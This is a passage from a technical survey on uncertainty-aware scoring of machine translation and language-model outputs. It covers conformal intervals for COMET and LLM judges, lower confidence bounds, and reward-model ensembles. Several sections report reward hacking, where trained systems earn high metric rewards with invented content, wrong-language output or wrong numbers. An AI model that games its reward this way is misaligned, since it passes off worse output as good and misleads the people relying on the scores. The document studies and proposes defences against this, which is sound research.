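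Zouhar and colleagues measured the search by COMET's own final score. They did not ask people to rate the chosen translations, so the results show only that the search finds the candidates COMET scores highest. If COMET overrates a candidate, a perfect search returns it sooner. In the earlier English–Russian experiment, choosing by COMET-QE lowered the human rating. An efficient search would have led to much the same outcome with less computation.

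The saving can increase the optimization pressure on the metric, because a developer who can score 400 candidates with the compute once needed for 200 may well do so. Doubling N in this way raises the divergence from the translation model only from about 4.3 to 5.0, so the added risk of overoptimization is small.

### Optimism in the search, pessimism in the choice

The search adds uncertainty to the score, whereas a pessimistic score subtracts it. Adding it is reasonable during the search, because wrongly favoring an uncertain candidate uses one more layer of computation, and that layer reduces the uncertainty. Subtracting it is reasonable after the search, because the system makes no further estimates before it returns a translation, so the user receives any mistake.

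The simplest combination changes only step 6, to return the candidate with the highest score − kσ. Suppose the budget runs out when one candidate has a score of 83 with a σ of 6 and another has a final score of 81 with a σ near zero. The original rule returns the first. With k = 1, the lower bounds are 77 and about 81, so the new rule returns the second. This might help at small budgets, but it protects only against unfinished computation, because once every candidate has its final score, σ and the penalty are close to zero.

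Guarding against a wrong metric requires the other error estimate, Instant Confidence COMET's prediction of how far its score is from human ratings. Zouhar and colleagues write that "high scores with very low confidence should better be ignored", but they do not use this estimate in their reranking. A system could do so by running the search first, keeping the ten highest-scoring candidates, and then using Instant Confidence COMET to choose the one with the highest lower confidence bound. The second stage would take only 5% of the compute needed to score all 200 candidates.

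Its weakness is that the search may discard the candidate the final rule would have preferred. Suppose A has a final score of 88 and an expected error of 15 points against human ratings, while B would have a final score of 82 and an expected error of 6. Converted to standard deviations, the errors are 18.8 and 7.5, so the pessimistic scores are 69.2 and 74.5, and the final rule would choose B. But if B's score after six layers is 80 with a σ of 3, its upper bound is 83, and the search will discard B before the final stage if ten or more candidates like A have already scored 88.

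A more consistent design would search for the highest pessimistic score from the start. Each layer would predict the final pessimistic score and how far its prediction is from that score, and the search would add this predicted distance as before. If B's pessimistic score is estimated at 72 after six layers, with a σ of 4, its upper bound is 76. This exceeds A's final 69.2, so B gets more computation and can still be selected.

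The safety of both designs would be limited by how well they estimate the metric's error relative to human scores. With an uncertainty correlation of 0.228, most large errors are hard to predict. Instant Confidence COMET also computes the score and the error estimate from the same encoder, so both are likely to be wrong about the same texts.

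## Conformal intervals for translation metrics and language-model judges

An error estimate from dropout, an ensemble or a trained predictor is not guaranteed to be large enough. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee by checking the estimates against held-out human ratings and rescaling the intervals until a chosen share of ratings, such as 90%, falls inside. This guarantee holds only on average over many texts, but selecting the best of many candidates requires one for the selected text.

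### How split conformal prediction works

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, starts from a finished metric and any estimate δ of its error, such as the spread of dropout runs. For 90% intervals, it has four steps:

1. Set aside n rated translations that played no part in training the metric.
2. For each one, divide the actual error by the estimated error: |rating − score| / δ.
3. Sort these ratios and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q̂.
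4. Give each new translation the interval from score − q̂δ to score + q̂δ.

With 99 held-out translations, q̂ is the 90th-smallest ratio. If that ratio is 2.4, a translation with a score of 80 and a δ of 5 gets an interval from 68 to 92.

The new translation's ratio is unknown without a human rating. If the translation comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new translations together would not change their joint distribution. The intervals remain valid even if the errors aren't normally distributed or δ is poor, although a poor δ makes many of them needlessly wide.

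Zerva and Martins state the exact guarantee, which is that average coverage is between 90% and 90% + 1/(n + 1). The average is also taken over possible held-out sets of n translations. For a single held-out set, the true coverage is typically about 3 percentage points away from 90% with 99 translations, and about 1 point away with 1,000.

A pessimistic score needs only the lower end of the interval. Replacing the ratio in step 2 with (score − rating) / δ gives a one-sided bound, score − q̂δ, which is the lower confidence bound with k = q̂. Conformal prediction therefore provides a way to set k, which the formula leaves open, but the k that gives the right coverage may not be the one that selects the best translations.

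### Coverage before and after

Zerva and Martins applied conformal prediction to COMET, using WMT20 direct assessments in 16 language pairs. They computed 90% intervals with each uncertainty method and counted how many contained the human rating. They also rescaled the variances to minimize calibration error, as Glushkova and colleagues had done.

| Method | Coverage as stated | After minimizing calibration error | After conformal prediction | q̂ | Average width |
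|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 23.8% | 66.6% | 90.0% | 8.01 | 2.63 |
| Ensemble | 29.1% | 66.2% | 91.3% | 7.06 | 3.07 |
| Heteroscedastic | 82.2% | 68.3% | 89.9% | 1.31 | 2.30 |
| Direct prediction | 86.2% | 66.1% | 89.9% | 1.14 | 2.49 |
| Quantile regression | 77.8% | – | 90.2% | 1.44 | 2.41 |

Quantile regression trains the metric to predict the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the rating directly. For the 5% quantile, the training loss penalizes overrating 19 times as heavily as underrating. Minimizing calibration error made the intervals of the two error-trained methods worse at the 90% level, because calibration error is an average over all confidence levels and minimizing it can improve some levels while worsening others.

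The intervals are wide. If the standardized ratings followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single interval used for every translation would need a width of 3.29 to cover 90% of the ratings. The best of the five methods produces intervals 30% narrower than that.

For the first four methods, q̂ multiplies 1.64 standard deviations, so dropout needs a margin of about 13 standard deviations on each side, compared with 1.9 for direct prediction. With a penalty of k = 13, small differences in spread would change scores a lot. The average dropout standard deviation here is about 0.1, and the penalties for two candidates at 0.08 and 0.12 would differ by more than half a standard deviation of human ratings, even though dropout's spread correlates only weakly with COMET's errors.

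*Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) uses a related method for quality estimation without references. The method rescales the error on each held-out translation to the estimated difficulty of the new translation, then adds it to the new translation's score. The sorted results form a full probability distribution, from which a user can find the probability that quality lies below any threshold. The difficulty estimate is the distance to the nearest neighbours in the training data, so the intervals widen for unfamiliar inputs.

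Compared with a fixed variance for every translation, this method reduced the calibration error in all six language pairs, from 13.88% to 2.06% for English–German and from between 2.8% and 4.2% to under 2% for the others. It hardly affected the detection of bad translations. The chance of ranking a translation from the worst tenth as riskier than one of the others was 62% for English–German, against 63% with the fixed variance, and 92% with both methods for Romanian–English. The intervals were also too wide to be very informative. For Estonian–English, the average 90% interval spanned about 55 points on a 100-point scale, which can cover both a translation with major mistakes and one that closely preserves the meaning.

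Giovannotti shuffled the data before splitting it, which makes the held-out and test translations exchangeable. On the original splits, the conformal method had a larger calibration error than the fixed variance in three of the six language pairs. Those splits came from the same shared task, so the shift between them was mild compared with the shift from ordinary translations to those a system finds by maximizing a metric.

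### Gaps between groups

Coverage that averages 90% across language pairs can still vary widely between them. With dropout as the underlying estimate, Zerva and Martins found coverage of 98.3% for English–Chinese but only 80.9% for Tamil–English. Direct prediction ranged from 78.6% for Pashto–English to 97.2% for English–Japanese. Heteroscedastic regression had the smallest range, from 86.2% to 94.3%. Computing a separate q̂ for each language pair brought coverage to between 87.7% and 91.7% for every method in every pair, but this requires enough rated translations for each pair.

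The gap in coverage between quality levels is harder to close. Among translations that people rated at −1.5 or lower, fewer than half of the dropout-based intervals contained the rating. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because selecting translations with very low ratings also selects for unusually harsh raters. But when a rating that low falls outside the interval, it is usually because the metric's score was too high, and overestimates also hurt a system that uses the metric to choose the best candidate.

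Zerva and Martins tried to correct this with a separate q̂ for each quality level. The true quality of a new translation is unknown, so they had to choose the level using the metric's score. Coverage of the worst translations rose but stayed far below 90%. A bad translation with a high score receives the q̂ for good translations, so the correction fails for the translations that need it most.

Coverage was also too low for translations with the smallest stated uncertainty. Ranking by a lower confidence bound favours these translations, so too little is subtracted from the candidates most likely to be selected. Using a separate q̂ for each level of stated uncertainty brought coverage close to 90% at every level. This correction can be applied to a new translation because its stated uncertainty is known.

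### Intervals for language-model judges

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to rate a text, often from 1 to 5. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built intervals from the probabilities a judge assigns to each of the five ratings. They fed these probabilities or their logarithms into nine conformal methods, calibrated on half of each dataset and tested on the other half, and repeated this for 30 random splits.

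On 1,600 summaries, the method they recommend, R2CCP, came close to the 90% coverage target. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, intervals for factual consistency averaged 0.69 points wide, with 90.9% coverage. Intervals for coherence averaged 2.62 points wide, about two-thirds of the scale, with 89.6% coverage. On four sets of reasoning problems with about 200 answers each, coverage was only 84% to 86%.

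Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small datasets caused the shortfall. Under the theorem, however, a small calibration set makes coverage vary more between splits without lowering its average. The shortfall persisted over 30 random splits, which suggests that the method did not fully meet the theorem's conditions. This could happen, for example, if it fitted its model of the ratings on the same answers it used for calibration. Rounding the ends of the intervals to the nearest possible rating raised coverage to between 87% and 90%.

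They also tried the midpoint of the interval as a new score. For fluency with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the mean squared error was 3.41 with the probability-weighted average of its ratings and 0.44 with the midpoint. The rank correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.319 to 0.330, so most of the improvement came from removing a general bias. Removing such a bias doesn't affect which candidate is chosen. The correlation rose more for coherence with a DeepSeek model as the judge, from 0.599 to 0.663.

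### A lower bound on judge scores for formal proofs

Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Monotonic Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization*, base an optimization method on a lower confidence bound for judge scores. Their system translates a theorem and its proof from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If Lean rejects the result, its quality counts as zero. Otherwise the quality is the average of three scores from 0 to 1, for preserving the logic, representing the mathematical objects correctly and writing clear code. GPT-4.1-mini estimates these scores by answering nine yes-or-no questions. For a result that Lean accepts, the lower bound is

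average judge score − average margin,

where each of the three margins is large enough to cover the judge's overrating with a stated probability.

The theory assumes that the judge's scores are stable, that valid margins exist and that the three dimensions are independent. If each margin fails 5% of the time, the combined bound fails at most 14.3% of the time under independence. Adding the three rates gives a limit of 15% without that assumption, so assuming independence improves the guarantee only slightly.

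The margins are a more serious limitation, because they are the same for every candidate. Subtracting them cannot change the order of two results that Lean accepts, and the system keeps whichever has the higher plain score. The paper proves that at each step either the true quality does not fall or the lower bound rises. Suppose the current version has a score and a true quality of 0.80, while a new one has a score of 0.90 but a true quality of 0.70. With an average margin of 0.25, the lower bound rises from 0.55 to 0.65. Both bounds are valid and the theorem holds, but the system has replaced a better formalization with a worse one.

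Over six rounds, the share of results that Lean accepted rose from 86.07% to 100% on miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level problems, and the overall score rose from 57.03% to 90.27%. On ProofNet, which has harder undergraduate problems, acceptance rose from 36.02% to 77.96% and the overall score from 18.75% to 52.45%. The acceptance rates are solid evidence of progress because Lean is an independent check. The overall scores are weaker evidence because they come partly from the same judge that selected the results, although ratings from a second judge model and one human expert showed a similar upward trend. On ProofNet, the judge's score for preserving the logic peaked at 61.83% in the third round and ended at 58.06%. Pessimism did not contribute to any of these results, since the margins never changed a choice between accepted results. Zhang and colleagues estimated the margins only afterwards,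 from one expert's ratings.

### The highest of 64 lower bounds

Selection weakens the guarantee even when the margins are valid and differ between candidates. Suppose a system generates 64 translations of a sentence, each with a lower bound that independently has a 90% chance of being below the translation's true quality. On average, 6.4 of the bounds are too high, and the probability that at least one is too high is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. The system then chooses the translation with the highest bound, which is more likely than the others to be too high.

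If all 64 translations deserve 70 points and the metric's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10, a valid 90% lower bound is the score minus 12.8. The highest of the 64 scores averages 93.4, so the highest bound averages 80.6, more than 10 points above the true quality. Because the translations are equally good, the highest bound is too high whenever any of the 64 bounds is. The winner's curse therefore affects bounds as well as scores, and a bound that is right 90% of the time for a random candidate is right 0.1% of the time for the selected one.

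The failure rate is lower when the candidates differ in true quality. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 10, the chosen bound is too high about 70% of the time. The rate falls further if the metric makes similar errors on all translations of one sentence, and it returns to 10% if the errors are identical. Real candidates for one sentence probably lie between these cases.

### Restoring the guarantee

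One remedy is to make each bound strict enough that all 64 are likely to hold together. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted failure rate by the number of candidates, which gives 10% / 64, or about 0.16%, for each bound. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most 10%, whether or not the errors are independent. In the example, the margin grows from 12.8 points to 29.6, and the highest bound falls from an average of 80.6 to 63.8.

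The correction also needs more ratings. A conformal bound with a 10% failure rate needs at least 9 rated held-out translations, and one with a 0.16% failure rate needs at least 639. For 10,000 candidates, the minimum is 99,999. If δ is the same for all candidates, the correction makes the bound more reliable but doesn't change which translation the system returns.

The other remedy is to calibrate on selected outputs. A developer runs the complete system on many source sentences, has people rate only the winning translations, and computes q̂ from the errors on those. A future winner is then exchangeable with the rated ones. In the example with differing quality, the margin is about 26.5 points, somewhat smaller than with the Bonferroni correction. The difference grows if candidates share errors, because the winners' errors already reflect this overlap.

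Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, calibrate on selected outputs in a simpler setting, where a judge labels an answer to a factual question as correct or incorrect. Their system accepts a verdict only if the judge's uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise it searches the web, queries the judge again with a second threshold, and abstains if the uncertainty is still too high. On a calibration set with known answers, they count the errors among accepted verdicts and compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate. They choose the pair of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this limit below a target. With a 20% target and a 14-billion-parameter judge, the system accepted about 45% of verdicts without a search on one benchmark.

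The proof covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but choosing the best pair means selecting among many bounds. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a version with a Bonferroni correction, which can raise the error limit substantially. If 100 accepted verdicts contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3% for a single pair of thresholds, but 15% after a correction for a million pairs.

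Calibrating a translation system on the winning candidates requires new human ratings whenever the generator, the metric, the number of candidates or the strength of the penalty changes. This could be feasible for best-of-N with fixed settings. Reinforcement learning, however, changes the generator at every training step, so ratings of earlier outputs gradually stop being exchangeable with ratings of current ones.

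## Translation systems optimized toward learned metrics

Researchers have optimized many translation systems toward COMET and related metrics, but apparently none toward a lower confidence bound on those scores. Several differently worded searches of the preprint literature turned up no experiment that used COMET's score minus its uncertainty to rerank candidates or as a training reward. The existing experiments do show which bad translations optimization leads to, which helps in judging whether subtracting uncertainty would have made a difference.

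### Rising rewards and falling quality

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained translation systems with a method called RAFT. The system generates eight translations of each source sentence, a quality estimation model scores them, and the system trains on the highest-scoring one. This amounts to best-of-eight selection repeated over 10 or 20 rounds. If an overrated translation gets the highest score, the system trains on it and produces more like it in the next round.

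They further trained two existing models, the language model LLaMA-2-7B and the translation model NLLB-200-1.3B, on two groups of language pairs. The first group was English–German and English–Chinese. The second was English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech, for which they used much less translated text. The table shows average BLEURT scores on the test sets when the reward came from COMET-QE-DA, a quality estimation model trained on direct assessments.

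| Starting model and languages | Before | RAFT | RAFT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, German and Chinese | 67.6 | 69.7 | **70.3** |
| LLaMA-2, Ukrainian and Czech | 58.6 | **69.6** | 69.5 |
| NLLB, German and Chinese | 61.2 | 61.7 | **63.1** |
| NLLB, Ukrainian and Czech | 59.4 | 41.4 | **65.9** |

In three of the four settings, BLEURT fell at some point during plain RAFT training while the reward kept rising. The milder declines don't show in the table because He and colleagues picked the checkpoint that did best on development data. In the worst setting, BLEURT fell from the start and ended 18 points lower.

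In one example, the source text is a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. A correct English translation received a reward of 2.84. A version that added five invented rules for responsible drinking received 5.60, and a German translation received 4.58. Such outputs were rare at first but could become much more common late in training.

RAFT+ assigns a reward of minus infinity to any translation that is in the wrong language or whose length relative to the source falls outside an allowed range, so the system never learns from it. This turned the 18-point loss into a gain of 6.6 points. For LLaMA-2, professional translators also judged RAFT+ output at least as good as the starting model's in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. However, plain RAFT had also raised BLEURT for those languages, so the human evaluation doesn't cover the setting where training collapsed.

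### Which of these errors uncertainty would have caught

He and colleagues did not estimate the reward's uncertainty, so the effect of penalizing it can only be inferred. With k = 1, a lower confidence bound would have rejected the invented rules only if their uncertainty exceeded that of the correct translation by more than 2.76 points. For the German version, the threshold is 1.74 points.

An ensemble of similar metrics would probably have failed to flag the wrong-language outputs. In the collapsed system, the average COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6 while BLEURT fell. He and colleagues suspect that COMET and the quality estimation model share a weakness in scoring such outputs. If COMET has this weakness even with a reference translation, five copies of the quality estimation model very likely have it too, and their scores would hardly differ. The scores would have differed much more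 in an ensemble that included BLEURT.

An error predictor trained on rated examples of both kinds of error could have flagged them, but a language detector and a length limit do this without ratings, at least for languages that the detector identifies reliably. Uncertainty would be more useful for hallucinations of normal length in the right language, which pass both checks and remain unsolved by He and colleagues. UA-COMET's ranking by risk might help here, since it found more critical errors than the plain score did, though only among unoptimized translations.

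### Wrong numbers and names

Some errors are so small that they barely change the metric's score. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for such errors by using COMET to choose among 100 sampled translations per sentence. In one case, the German source gave 1970 as the year a musician left his band, but the chosen translation gave 1980.

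They then measured how well the numbers in each chosen translation matched those in the source, and how well people's names matched those in the reference. The table gives F1 scores, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Method | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | **95.9** | **95.7** | **71.6** | **70.0** |
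| Chosen by chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| Chosen by COMET, direct assessments | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| Chosen by COMET, MQM | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| Chosen by COMET, retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

Beam search has an advantage because it looks for probable translations, whereas random samples contain more mistakes. The fairer comparison is with chrF++, which counts shared character and word sequences and was used to select from the same samples. Some mismatches are also harmless, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". Amrhein and Sennrich checked by hand and found genuine errors in 7.2% of numbers when translations were selected with the direct-assessment version of COMET, 16.6% with the MQM version, and 4.4% with BLEU.

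To find the cause, they altered one detail at a time in a good translation and measured the drop in its average COMET score. Altering a noun lowered the score by 0.232 points on average, a name by 0.068 and a number by only 0.037. Replacing a single digit lowered it by 0.024 points in English and 0.011 in German. Two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so a slightly better wording can easily raise the score by more than a wrong date lowers it.

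They also retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples in which they had corrupted a number or a name and lowered the rating. This helped, but COMET still did worse than chrF++ on most of the measures, as the last row of the table shows. They suspect that XLM-R, the language model inside COMET, represents different numbers and rare names too similarly for later training to separate them.

If so, subtracting uncertainty would not help much either. Dropout runs, ensemble members and error predictors built on XLM-R all start from nearly identical representations of "1970" and "1980", so they should assign both nearly the same uncertainty. Suppose the correct translation scores 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and a better-worded one with the wrong year scores 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.21. The correct one ranks higher only if k exceeds 5. An error predictor might learn that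 sentences with dates are risky, but that would lower both scores.

### Human ratings of output chosen by one metric

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) generated 128 candidate translations per sentence with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a strong translation system, and used various metrics to choose among them. Annotators then marked MQM errors in the chosen translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs, with the same person rating every version of a segment.

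Choosing translations by a single metric generally did not improve on greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token each time. In four cases, including MetricX for Chinese–English, the translations were significantly worse. On Chinese user reviews, for example, translations chosen by MetricX score had fewer fluency errors than greedy decoding (0.22 points against 0.51) but more accuracy errors (2.36 against 1.23).

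Annotators rated the translations chosen by MetricX-QE, the reference-free version of MetricX, as worse than those from greedy decoding, but other neural metrics did not reveal the problem. The largest versions of xCOMET and CometKiwi both scored the MetricX-QE choices higher (84.4 against 82.3 for xCOMET and 78.3 against 76.8 for CometKiwi). The character-based metric chrF fell from 57.2 to 49.3, but it also falls for good paraphrases.

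Kovacs and colleagues got better results with an ensemble, ranking the 128 candidates under each of several metrics and choosing the one with the best average rank. An ensemble of neural and word-matching metrics significantly outperformed greedy decoding and was the best system in five of the six language pairs. This rule does not penalize disagreement among the metrics, so a pessimistic score has to outperform it to justify the penalty.

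In one of their examples, a seller says an item has not shipped yet. Selection with MetricX and xCOMET produced a translation that says the item is out of stock. That translation scored 0.70 on CometKiwi, against 0.83 for the greedy one, and 0.68 on COMET, against 0.74. Here the disagreement between metrics did point to the error.

Kovacs and colleagues also defined a pessimistic rule, rankMax, which picks the candidate whose worst rank across the metrics is best. If three metrics rank one candidate 1st and a fourth ranks it 60th, while all four rank another candidate 20th, averaging the ranks selects the first candidate and rankMax selects the second. This is the closest published method to a pessimistic translation score, but the annotators did not rate its choices. A bad rank from any one metric can also rule out a candidate, even if the metric is a weak one such as TER, which counts the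 word edits needed to match the reference.

Selection by a single metric had done better in earlier human evaluations. In *RMBR*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2022) asked three annotators to rank translations of 500 German sentences. Translations chosen by COMET won 28% of their comparisons, against 12% for ordinary beam search. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that such selection mostly made older systems more fluent, which offset the loss of accuracy, but that newer systems are already fluent, so the loss is no longer offset.

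### The uncertainty term in regularized reranking

The method in *RMBR*, regularized minimum Bayes risk reranking, looks at first like a pessimistic score. It adds weighted terms to a candidate's average COMET similarity to the other candidates,

total score = similarity + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …,

and two of the possible terms measure uncertainty. However, this is the uncertainty of the translation model and not of COMET. The dropout term is the average negative log-probability that repeated dropout runs of the translation model give the candidate. The entropy term averages how evenly the translation model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

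The dropout term is an average log-probability, not a measure of spread, so it mostly repeats the ordinary log-probability that the tested version of the score already included. On one German–English test set, adding it raised BLEU from 34.91 to 34.95 and BLEURT from 17.89 to 17.90. The entropy term brought them to 35.24 and 18.34, while a quality estimation score brought them to 35.62 and 19.96. Zhang and colleagues found no further gain from combining quality and uncertainty terms. These results give little evidence about a penalty on COMET's own uncertainty, because the method never estimates it.

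### How recent training protects its rewards

Reinforcement learning papers from 2025 and 2026 protect their rewards by other means. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on colloquial Chinese–English video subtitles. Its reward model had learned to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from the starting model's with 99.5% accuracy. The reward kept rising during training, but the resulting model was worse than one simply fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations, and it sometimes earned high rewards by adding content not in the source.

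To fix this, they repeatedly retrain the reward model on the current system's output, along with some older output, and also train it to predict BLEU. Using current output directly addresses distribution shift. The method needs no new human ratings because it always treats GPT-4o's translation as better than the system's, but this assumption fails when the system's translation is better. GPT-4o was also one of the two judges of the subtitle results.

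Liu and colleagues added explicit checks after their system learned to write in the wrong language. Wrong-language output receives MetricX's lowest score, −25. Other output receives its MetricX score plus 20 times a word-alignment score, which falls if the translation omits source words or adds extra ones. The table shows each part's contribution to translation from a set of representative languages. The xCOMET scores include a penalty for wrong-language output.

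| Reward | BLEU | xCOMET | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.73 | 65.73 | 7.67% | 83 |
| MetricX only | 1.47 | 0.01 | 92.43% | 40 |
| With language check | 12.38 | **70.84** | **3.96%** | 79 |
| With language check and word alignment | **18.11** | 70.25 | 4.44% | **65** |

The last two columns come from a separate count of errors, in which the reference translations averaged 62 tokens. With only the language check, xCOMET rose while BLEU fell, probably because the translations still contained too much text. The alignment score fixed this but rewarded copied source words, so Liu and colleagues also needed a tool that detects mixed-language text. Annotators preferred the final system to the starting model in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese cases and 51% of English–Kannada cases. They preferred the starting model in 24% and 10%, respectively.

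Two other systems include word or character matching in the reward. *Translation with Thought* combines COMET with BLEU and subtracts a penalty for repetition. COMET and BLEU both rose during training, but this is weak evidence of better translations because the reward contains both. *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds CometKiwi to chrF++ or BLEU and gives a reward of −1 to endless or repetitive output. The system also corrects its own drafts, and training gives the corrections more weight because their average reward varies less from sample to sample. That variance comes from sampling translations, so it does not measure how wrong CometKiwi might be.

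None of these four rewards subtracts the metric's uncertainty. The explicit checks work well against failures the researchers have already seen. BLEU or chrF++ is a second metric with different weaknesses, but it favours translations that use the reference's wording.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test could start with reranking, where every scoring rule can be applied to the same candidates. One translation model would generate 1,024 candidates for each of 400 source sentences. The test would then use each rule to select a translation from the first 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates, and from all 1,024. Experiments with reward model ensembles already follow this plan, but they use a simulated true reward instead of human judgments.

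The test should compare at least three scoring rules: the score of one metric, the plain mean of an ensemble, and that mean minus k standard deviations, with k fixed beforehand on separately rated translations. The plain mean is the essential control because averaging alone improved human ratings in the study by Kovacs and colleagues. The two ensemble rules should run once with five copies of COMET and once with five metrics of different kinds, rescaled to a common range. All candidates should first pass a language and length check, since those errors already have a simpler remedy.

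An unrelated metric could score every chosen translation, but a neural metric trained on similar ratings would share the ensemble's biases. A character-based metric such as chrF is a safer warning sign, and MQM annotators should make the final judgment. They would rate at most 26 translations per sentence, including one unselected candidate as a baseline, and fewer where rules choose the same translation. If the difference between two rules has a standard deviation of 4 MQM points across sentences, 400 sentences give a standard error of 0.2, so a true difference below about 0.4 points would be hard to detect.

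Pessimism would have reduced overoptimization if human ratings under the plain mean peaked and then declined as the candidate pool grew, while ratings under the pessimistic score reached a higher peak and declined less. If the peak were no higher, the penalty might only be weakening selection, which a smaller pool would do with less computation. If ratings under the plain mean never declined, the penalty would have no decline to prevent at these pool sizes. The same comparison would then need to use reinforcement learning, which can move the output much further from the original model than choosing from 1,024 candidates does.

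## Reward model ensembles tested against a simulated true reward

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the test for reward models that translation research lacks. They optimized a language model against the mean of five reward models and against two pessimistic scores computed from the same five, then measured how true quality changed. They could use up to 12,500 answers per prompt because a large model replaced human judges.

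### A large model in place of human raters

The design comes from Gao and colleagues. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to score 100,000 pairs of answers and always labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. They held back 10% of the pairs for validation and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

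Coste and colleagues rebuilt this setup with public models:

1. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of following instructions.
2. They used it to generate two answers to each of 46,000 instructions.
3. They scored both answers with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the gold judge, and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. In a second version of the data, they swapped the label in 25% of the pairs.
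4. They trained five small reward models on these labels, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each.
5. They optimized the 1.4-billion-parameter model against the five combined and tracked the gold score.

The instructions and the gold judge come from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator built for research on learning from human feedback without the cost of human raters. The judge was trained on human preferences. The swapped labels imitate disagreement between people, who typically agree on 60 to 75% of such comparisons.

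All five reward models learned from the same data, including the same swapped labels. They differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the layer that produces the score. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

### Choosing among 12,500 answers

Generating and scoring 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU. The same answers also gave results for every smaller N. If one sorts them by reward-model score, the answer in position i from the bottom is the best of n randomly drawn ones with probability

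C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(12,500, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score for best-of-n.

With 44-million-parameter reward models and clean labels, all three ensemble rules ended about 30% above the single models' average, and none overoptimized. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75%, but the gold score peaked and then declined under the mean, while it showed no decline under the minimum or the variance penalty (λ = 0.5).

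These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale. Coste and colleagues also report win rates, which measure how often an ensemble's answer gets a higher gold score than a single model's answer to the same prompt. The variance penalty's win rate was 57.2% with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones, so label noise hardly changed it. The noise may have made the single models' failures worse, which would affect the average score more than the win rate.

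The single reward model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A developer who trains several reward models and keeps the one with the best validation result could therefore easily pick one that overoptimizes. Using an ensemble removes the need to pick a single model.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Coste and colleagues then trained the language model for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty gave the best final gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold score was considerably lower.

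Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty works like early stopping, which suggests an explanation. With a single reward model, quality starts to fall early, so the penalty has to keep the model close to its starting point and gives up much of the possible gain. If a pessimistic reward delays the decline, a much weaker penalty is enough. With the penalty set to 0.01, the gold score under the ensembles remained stable even when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps. The ensembles also kept their advantage when 35% of the labels were wrong.

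*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reported a less favourable result using AlpacaFarm instructions, a gold judge based on Llama 3 8B, and reward models based on the smaller TinyLlama. Training against the minimum score from an ensemble still led to overoptimization, as did ordinary PPO. This doesn't necessarily contradict Coste and colleagues, since the minimum alone did not stop overoptimization in their experiments either.

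Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the model trained on a single reward model repeated several times that Seattle-Tacoma is "a major hub". The model trained with the variance penalty gave a shorter, less repetitive answer, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Coste and colleagues present such samples as signs of strong quality. In this sample, the penalty seems to have reduced rambling but not improved factual accuracy, which small reward models probably cannot check.

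### What the penalty adds to the average

Including the plain mean as a control separates the benefit of averaging from that of the penalty. The table gives win rates against single reward models, so 50% means no improvement. All results are with 25% label noise.

| Optimization | Size of each reward model | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% | **61.3%** |
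| Best-of-12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% | **58.2%** |
| Best-of-12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | **73.8%** |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | **59.0%** |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | **63.1%** |

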